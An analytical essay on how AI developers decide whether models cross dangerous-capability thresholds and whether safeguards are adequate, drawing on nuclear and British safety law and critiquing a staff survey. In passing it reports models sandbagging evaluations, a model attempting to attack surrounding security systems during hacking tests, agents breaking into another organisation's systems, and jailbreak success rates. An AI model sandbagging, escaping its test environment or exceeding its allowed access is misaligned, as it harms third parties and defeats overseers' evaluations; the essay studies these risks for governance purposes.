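A company that applies a standard to itself lacks the independent judge who would decide in court whether a driver's speed was excessive. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment, and thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to judge developers' arguments. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, said in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it preferred honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also noted that the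 new public reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. It runs automated tests on each new model and chooses "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges all the evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI says it needs automated tests because it releases models so often, which is close to Kaplow's argument for rules.

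An indicative threshold serves the same purpose as the $0.9m payroll trigger. It would work better if crossing it always required an investigation and if outsiders could see the chosen score, but the framework guarantees neither.

### "Not shown" and "ruled out"

Even a clear threshold leaves open whether the evidence must show that a model has reached it or that it hasn't. Suppose that, after all the tests, a committee believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The committee can clear the model if the criterion is "the evidence does not show that the model has reached the threshold", but not if it is "the evidence rules out that the model has reached the threshold". By the earlier calculation, if wrongly clearing a model is ten times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the chance must be below about 9% to clear a model, so the committee should not clear this one.

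The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for dangerous capabilities. A developer that runs fewer and weaker tests is more likely to be able to sign under "not shown", whereas weak tests count against it under "ruled out".

Developers' policies are inconsistent about how much proof this conclusion requires. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to clear the model. In version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic "determine[s]" that one of two cases applies, but the threshold for sabotage applies once it is "plausible" that widely trusted AI systems could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A 20% chance might well be enough to call something "plausible" but not enough to "determine" that it is true.

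OpenAI's framework is closer to "not shown". If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

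On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and its largest planned run remained on hold. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. By that date, Astra had spent 25 days neither cleared nor shown to be dangerous. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it could have put off the precautions for Astra until September.

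A criterion should therefore have a third outcome, "not ruled out", and state what follows from it. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August OpenAI took a milder course and continued the work that met the new requirements. That may have been reasonable, but the company had to decide it at the time, under pressure.

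No amount of testing can prove that a model lacks an ability, which makes "ruled out" a difficult criterion to meet. As models improve, a strict committee might find that it can't rule out anything, and the criterion would stop separating the dangerous models from the rest. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automated research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The staff survey that METR criticised is an example of such an assessment. Anthropic had already committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Taking a precaution regardless of the threshold works when the precaution is only a report, but is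 much less attractive when it is to stop development.

### Finding an ability and finding none

A single success can be strong evidence that a model has an ability. Suppose testers try a model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range imitates a hardened company network, and the model breaks into it without help in every run, for about $100 each time.

Reviewers would still have to allow for the test conditions. If nobody was defending the network, the result doesn't show that the model could beat an alert security team. One simulated network also falls short of the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in one half of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The result is better evidence for the other half, which covers new strategies for attacking hardened targets when the model has only a high-level goal. But reviewers wouldn't have to ask whether the testers'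 prompts were good enough, since the model succeeded.

Now suppose another model fails every run on the same range. To conclude that the model can't do the task, reviewers also need an argument that the tests drew out its full ability.

The number of attempts is part of that argument. Suppose a model fails ten times out of ten. A model with a 26% chance of success at each attempt would still fail all ten about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't comfortably rule out a success rate that high. An attacker may also need only one success. If the true rate is 5%, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and at $100 a run, those attempts would cost $5,000.

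More attempts with the same setup can't show what a better setup would achieve. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for further training. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best, but it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

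A model might also deliberately underperform (sandbagging). OpenAI's two listed responses are to use elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or to make a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. A negative finding is therefore only as strong as the argument that the testers matched a capable attacker and that the model did not sandbag.

### The case for a single number

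A numerical threshold would prevent much of this disagreement, because a developer could commit to it publicly, outsiders could check it, and nobody could reinterpret it just before a release. But test scores, the numbers developers have used most, become less informative over time.

To rule out a dangerous capability, developers often rely on a test that is easier than the dangerous task. If a model can't answer textbook questions about a laboratory method, it almost certainly can't guide a novice through the method. Once the model saturates the test by answering nearly all the questions correctly, reviewers lose this reason for thinking it can't guide the novice, although the high score doesn't show that it can. A saturated test is also bad at separating models, because two with very different abilities may score 97% and 98%. A threshold tied to that test would soon be out of date.

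In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't wear out in this way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, testers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate

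loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Testers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so perplexity could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity, another name for the loss, reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what those abilities will be. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross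 until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

There is a good case for limiting pre-training perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, accepts that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is a concrete measurement. They support the proposal, although they think other ways of slowing AI development would be better.

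Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

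OpenAI's own figures also support this. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the company's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would spot this at once but might miss something subtler. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

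Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 175. If the first divides the page into 200 tokens and the second into 250, their losses per token are 0.875 and 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for the comparison.

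A deeper problem for a sign-off is that nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it has a dangerous ability. A committee could know that the loss is 0.71 and still not know whether the model can help a novice make a weapon. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

Loss is more useful for triggering an investigation. A developer could require new tests whenever a model's loss falls below that of every model already examined. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 shows why developers must still test when loss is unchanged. Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss alongside overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but a committee would again have to decide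 what to do when they conflict.

### A criterion that two reviewers could apply

A vague criterion might read: "The model does not significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make biological weapons." To make it usable, a developer has to specify the people, the baseline, the amount of help and the burden of proof. One possible version allows the committee to sign only if it has the results of the following trial:

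- Two groups of people with undergraduate science degrees, and no specialist training, attempt a harmless laboratory task. Outside experts chose the task beforehand because it requires the same skills as the hardest steps in making a weapon.
- One group may use the internet and the best AI models of 2023. The other may also use the new model, in its final version and with its refusals removed, and has help from somebody skilled at prompting it.
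- The difference between the groups' success rates is below 10 percentage points, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data).

If the whole interval is above 10 points, the committee records that the model has reached the threshold. If the interval includes 10 points, the committee records "not ruled out" and applies the stronger protection until somebody produces better evidence.

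Suppose each group has 100 people, and 5 succeed without the new model and 9 with it. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 11. The committee could sign under a "not shown" criterion, since the data are consistent with the model giving no help, but it can't sign under this criterion, because the data are also consistent with an 11-point increase. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 9, and the committee could sign.

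Two reviewers with these results would reach the same conclusion. They might still disagree about whether the task is a fair substitute for the real one, or whether 10 points is too generous given how large the harm could be. They can argue about this before the trial, when neither of them knows which answer would delay the release.

A trial like this takes time and money, and a developer that frequently releases models can't repeat it for each one. It could instead run cheap automated tests on every model and repeat the trial when a score rises by more than an amount set in advance. The developer should choose that amount as carefully as the 10 points. It should also measure each increase from the last model that went through the full trial, not the last model it released, because otherwise a series of small increases could take the models past the threshold without triggering a new trial.

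## Written criteria for concluding that safeguards are adequate

When a committee can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, the decision to release it depends on whether the committee judges the safeguards adequate. For example, when OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, it also announced that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

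To check a conclusion that safeguards are adequate, a reviewer has to know what would make it wrong. That depends on whom the safeguards must stop, which harm they must prevent, how long they must work, and what the remaining risk is compared with. The written criteria have to state all four, because a change in any of them can reverse the conclusion.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, not theft by one of the few employees capable of it. A security system that would stop outside criminals but not a skilled engineer on the staff could now pass a standard it would previously have failed.

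OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would be severe only under the second definition, although OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers smaller harms.

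Attackers keep trying and share what works, so a filter that survives a week of testing may fail after a month of public use. Reviewers therefore also need to know how quickly staff would notice and respond. In August, OpenAI set a time limit for monitoring its own research. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. Reviewers can check the logs to see whether staff did this.

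Whether safeguards are adequate can depend on what the remaining risk is compared with. It could be higher than the risk without the model but lower than the risk from a competitor's model with no filter. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so the same filter could be judged inadequate one month and adequate the next because a competitor released a riskier model.

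### Comparison with a reference case

One way to define "adequate" is to name an existing safeguard and require the new one to be at least as good. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic does this for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, promising filters "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic introduced those first classifiers in 2025 and trained them on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from 86% to 4.4%.

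Reviewers can test this promise by running the same attacks against both filters. They first have to choose the attacks, because Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how to measure robustness. A new filter might block more automated attacks than the old one but take a patient expert less time to bypass.

Even a fair comparison of two filters leaves out how capable the models behind them are. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and the filter stops all but 10. If each of those 10 has a 1 in 100 chance of making a working weapon with the old model's help, the expected number of weapons is 0.1 a year. If a new model raises that chance to 1 in 10, the expected number is 1 a year, even though the filter is as robust as before. The old filter may also have been inadequate from the start.

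OpenAI's evidence for Astra is largely of this kind. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the announcement doesn't include a score that Astra had to reach, so a reviewer can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough or whether 95% would have been too low. (The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past separate filters and monitoring.)

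Anthropic also wants its testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It ties this goal to the threshold for automated research. Reviewers could check it by giving both groups the same filter for the same time and comparing what they find. But the company could reach the goal either by hiring better testers or by offering bounties so small that the best outsiders stay away. Even if the staff find more jailbreaks than the outsiders, both groups may have missed the one that a real attacker would use.

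A developer can also judge its safeguards against a competitor's. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, though that last condition is easy to meet if the competitor has almost none.

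### A "strong argument"

For the same known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. The argument will probably have to show that jailbreaks can't get past the safeguards reliably and for long. Anthropic recommends a higher standard for novel weapons, under which even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

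This is a recommendation for the whole industry. As GovAI explains, Anthropic doesn't commit to following such recommendations regardless of what its competitors do, although the company says it expects to meet this one. GovAI also notes that Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment that, once its models could automate the work of a junior researcher, it would produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels.

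Unlike a comparison of filters, an argument can address the harm directly. Reviewers can check whether it covers both misuse and theft, whether evidence supports each step, and whether the testers were as capable as the attackers described in the conclusion. For example, a reviewer can identify a specific gap if the argument concerns well-funded teams but the testers were part-time hobbyists.

Reviewers can't check whether the argument is "strong" without deciding how much doubt they will accept. "Significantly more likely" has the same problem as "significantly help" in the capability threshold, and it is even harder to interpret when a model has many users. Suppose a model raises each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 100 billion to 2 in 100 billion. With a billion users, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise from about 1% to about 2%, but a developer could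 argue that no individual had become noticeably more dangerous.

An argument can also be convincing because its writers never thought of the route an attacker will take. A reviewer who checks only the written steps will then approve it.

### A list of required measures

A developer can avoid judging arguments by listing the measures that must be in place. OpenAI's framework lists security measures for models at the High level, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, multi-person approval for changes to critical systems, 24-hour on-call staff and third-party audits. Reviewers can check most of these items quickly, and two reviewers will usually agree.

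Reviewers may know that a developer follows security principles such as multi-person approval and still not know whether the model is secure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is impossible to evaluate the level of security from such principles. For example, a developer would still have multi-person approval if an employee approved every request without reading it.

A developer may also have a safeguard but not apply it everywhere it is needed. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards it was then using on its public products would have prevented the incident. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the research it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools. A reviewer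 could truthfully have ticked "monitoring in place" on a checklist despite these gaps.

Lists also go out of date. Anthropic's earlier policies specified the controls for future levels of danger. The company now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should cover. As before, choosing a standard over a rule makes it harder for an outsider to identify a lapse.

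### OpenAI's test and the EU's acceptance rules

OpenAI's test for safeguards against misuse combines measurement with judgment. Staff identify how a severe harm could happen, choose safeguards for each path to it, decide how to measure each safeguard, and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. The framework suggests measuring how many resources testers need to get past a filter, how many accounts they can open without detection, and how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak. This approach replaced repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, which OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses an ordinary test question may still answer it when an attacker disguises it.

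The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

The European Union published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help developers comply with its AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. As of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

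| | OpenAI | *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion required | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is "acceptable" |
| Who sets the level | OpenAI | The developer, which must justify it |
| Test for a safeguard | An efficacy threshold for each one | "Sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaking |
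| Allowance for error | Treats capability results as a lower bound | A safety margin that covers weak tests and failing safeguards |
| Reopening | A review if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working | The developer lists beforehand the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail |

Both documents leave a gap by letting a company decide for itself how much risk is too much. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would satisfy OpenAI. Under the Code, developers define "acceptable" themselves, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they do so in advance, because they then can't relax their standards just before a release. They can still change the criteria between releases, but they must log how and why.

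The safety margin may be the Code's most useful addition. Suppose a developer accepts a filter if no more than 1 attacker in 1,000 gets past it, and tests put the rate at 0.6 per 1,000. If similar tests have underestimated the true rate by up to a factor of 3, the developer should plan for 1.8 per 1,000, and the filter fails. The Code doesn't prescribe a factor, but it requires the margin to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been and the possibility that somebody will bypass or switch off a safeguard.

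OpenAI's own example of a margin covers only error about a model's abilities, not error about the filter. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

The Code is clearly better than ISSA 5000 at setting out when a judgment should be reopened. A developer that writes "this justification fails if an attacker can bypass the filter with a trick that works on every question" tells outsiders which discovery would prove the justification wrong. Practitioners who only "consider" materiality under ISSA 5000 don't have to record anything as specific.

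### "Adequate protection" in US nuclear law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires American nuclear regulators to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to the health and safety of the public, but Congress did not define the phrase.

At first, this left almost everything to the regulator's experts. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a company continue building the experimental Fermi reactor in Michigan, holding that the regulator could postpone its definitive safety finding until the plant was ready to operate. The regulator later licensed the reactor, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

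In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that "adequate protection" does not mean zero risk, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, only when deciding whether to require more than that. Two years later, the same court allowed the commission to keep deciding what was adequate case by case, without a general definition.

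The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission narrowed the meaning of "adequate protection" mostly through detailed regulations. For example, the operator of a conventional reactor has had to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal around the fuel at or below 2,200°F in a serious loss-of-coolant accident. The commission presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately protected, so an inspector can check the temperature calculation without having to decide what "adequate" means. In 1986 the commission also set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, but it did not make this goal the legal definition of adequate protection.

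The presumption works only for accidents that the regulations anticipate. After an earthquake and tsunami cut power to Japan's Fukushima reactors in 2011, the commission ordered American plants to prepare ways of cooling their fuel after a similar disaster, because it judged that adequate protection required this. Its rules expressly allow it to redefine adequate protection for plants that are already licensed.

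### "Gross disproportion" in Britain

British law takes cost into account from the start. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that courts had already interpreted in mining cases. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

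In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a rare geological fault caused a roof to fall on a miner. The House of Lords decided for the employer because such a fall was too unlikely to justify the burden of propping up the roof. Together, the two cases give an employer some idea of how much precaution the law requires.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considered a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Its advice on "gross disproportion" starts from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public.

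Suppose a plant has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an explosion that would kill 10 members of the public, and it will run for 20 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.02. If preventing a death is worth £2m, removing the risk is worth £40,000. With a factor of 10, the owner should spend up to £400,000. The owner must therefore install a device that removes the risk for £300,000, but may refuse one that costs £2m.

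A company can satisfy this duty while the risk stays high, if every further precaution is extremely expensive. The upper limits matter for this reason, because an activity whose risk exceeds them should not normally go ahead. In a prosecution, the employer must also prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

An AI committee could apply this last point without knowing the exact risk by requiring the developer to list each extra safeguard it considered but rejected, with the cost and the reason. Developers know many of these costs. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A reviewer can check whether the developer rejected a cheap and obvious measure, even if nobody can calculate how many lives it would save.

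### What AI lacks

Nuclear inspectors and British employers rarely have to interpret a statute from scratch, because they can look up a regulation, a code of practice or a similar case. AI has no comparable body of decisions. Developers that follow the EU Code send their reports to the EU's AI Office, which must protect confidential information, so its view of one company's filter will not automatically become guidance for other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether the safeguards on a model they want to release are adequate.

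More decisions would not completely solve the problem. A temperature limit for metal can last for decades, but attackers look for ways around a filter, so one that was good practice in January may be useless by June. Factories can also estimate risk from long records of ordinary accidents, whereas AI developers are trying to prevent catastrophes that have not happened.

Some shared guidance may come sooner. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If several companies used the same ratings, a reviewer could compare their filters, and a regulator could later adopt one of the ratings as a limit.

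### A criterion for one filter

Imagine a developer whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer plans to offer the model to the public behind a filter that reads every question and answer. Its committee may sign "the filter is adequate" for up to six months if all of these conditions hold:

- Thirty outside testers, each with experience of jailbreaking and a biologist to advise them, have spent 100 hours apiece trying to get past the filter. They represent small groups without the support of a government.
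- No tester obtained correct answers to 8 or more of 10 questions. Other biologists chose the questions beforehand because a novice could not get through the hardest steps in making a weapon without the answers.
- On the day of the sign-off, staff sent a forbidden question through every product and connection that gives access to the model, and the filter blocked it each time.
- In an unannounced drill, staff blocked a newly reported jailbreak within 24 hours.
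- The developer has listed the further safeguards it rejected, with their costs and its reasons.

The committee must reopen the decision if any of the following happens:

- Somebody finds a jailbreak that would have counted as a success in the test, and staff take more than 24 hours to block it.
- The developer changes the filter, or the filter stops working on any route for more than an hour.
- The developer retrains or replaces the model, and its score on a fixed set of laboratory questions rises by more than 5 points from the version the testers attacked.
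- The developer decides to publish the weights, which would let people run the model without the filter.

Until the committee signs again, or if the six months run out, only users whose identity and work the developer has checked may use the model for biology.

If all 30 testers fail, the committee can rule out a success rate above about 10%, using the same calculation as for the model that failed all ten attempts. If one tester succeeds, the committee can rule out only rates above about 15% and can't sign. The developer may fix the filter and try again, but must use 30 new testers, because retesting with the same people would show only that the filter now blocks the one trick the developer already knew about.

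Reviewers might reasonably object that 10% is too high. If five capable groups a year each had a 10% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. Lowering the limit to 1% would reduce this to about 5%, but the developer would need 299 testers to try and all of them to fail. At $100 an hour, that test would cost about $3m instead of $300,000. A developer that chose the cheaper test would have to explain why spending another $2.7m was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

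## Expert surveys, probability words and confidence figures

A committee can count how many testers got past a filter, but it has no similar measure of whether a model could do a researcher's job, so developers ask the staff who work with the model. Their opinions can be valuable, but an answer can't be more precise than the scale used to give it. If a thermometer shows only whether water is above or below 50°C, sixteen careful readings of "below 50°C" won't reveal whether the water is about to freeze.

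### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, but most of its tests for this were no longer informative. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the model reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tests. On a second set it scored 0.613. The designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so the second set could no longer rule this out either.

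Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming some improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through long tasks). Anthropic included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

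Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. METR, which saw the questions and summaries of what happened next, gives a fuller account. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five chose other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

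One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

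The missing answer matters less than the limited choice of answers, because someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. By the earlier calculation, if wrongly clearing a model is ten times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the committee needs the chance to be below about 9%. Even a unanimous survey on this scale can't establish that. The staff's estimates could have risen from 1% to 49% without changing a single answer, so the survey was an extremely imprecise review of those estimates.

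METR had other complaints about the survey's design. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stronger level of protection, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both the framing and the placement of the question could nudge people towards the reassuring answer.

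The follow-up could also have biased the results. Suppose four people misread the question and make the model look too capable, while four others misread it and make the model look not capable enough. If the company contacts only the first four and they correct their answers, all the remaining mistakes make the model look less capable than it is. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

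METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well, because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers. In one 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but those developers misjudged their own work on tasks they had just finished, whereas Anthropic was asking its staff to forecast what a model could do after three months of improvements that nobody had made yet. The same staff's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so they probably weren't all measuring the same thing.

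METR, which accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of outside evidence, recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model, and it suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research. The new answer option is probably the best of these ideas, because it takes no extra effort and, without it, even a thousand respondents choosing from the original options couldn't have reported a 1% chance.

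### What fifteen answers can rule out

The size of the sample limits the conclusion in a different way. The calculation is the same as for the model that failed all ten attempts. If s is the share of similar staff who would have given a contrary answer, then (1 − s)¹⁵ = 0.05 at the upper limit, which gives

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

Up to 18% of similar staff, nearly one in five, could therefore have disagreed. The limit is higher if Anthropic's summary is less generous to the model:

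| Answers counted | Contrary answers | 95% upper bound on the share who would dissent |
|---|---|---|
| After the follow-up, leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| After the follow-up, treating the missing answer as contrary | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers only | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Most of the reassurance came from the follow-up conversations, about which outsiders know the least.

The 18% is an upper bound on the share of people who would dissent, not the chance that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. People who work in the same building with the same tools can all be wrong for the same reason. For example, perhaps nobody had yet built the scaffolding that would have let the model do much better. If Anthropic had asked 1,000 people and none had dissented, the upper bound would fall to 0.3%, but a mistake they all shared would be just as likely as before. Any dissenters might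 also be wrong.

The formula also assumes random selection and independent answers, but Anthropic chose people for variety and then talked to some of them, so even 18% is a rough figure.

A larger survey was feasible, since Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how its staff use Claude. If none of 132 people had put the chance above 50%, the upper bound on the share of people who hold that view would have been about 2%. This still would not help a committee that needs to know whether the chance is above 9%.

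### Later judgments

Anthropic repeated the exercise in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that one of 18 staff thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Four more gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one this time.

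Publishing the first answers was an improvement because it let readers see the disagreement. But only five of the 18 answers (28%) were contrary, slightly below the 31% for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic describes a striking leap in ability between the two models. Either the survey was too crude to detect the difference, or staff had changed their idea of what a replacement would have to do.

Anthropic also had no investigation trigger. Five contrary answers led to conversations with the respondents in February but not in April, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion both times. If it had decided beforehand that, say, three contrary answers would require a closer look by people outside the team, an outsider could have checked whether that happened.

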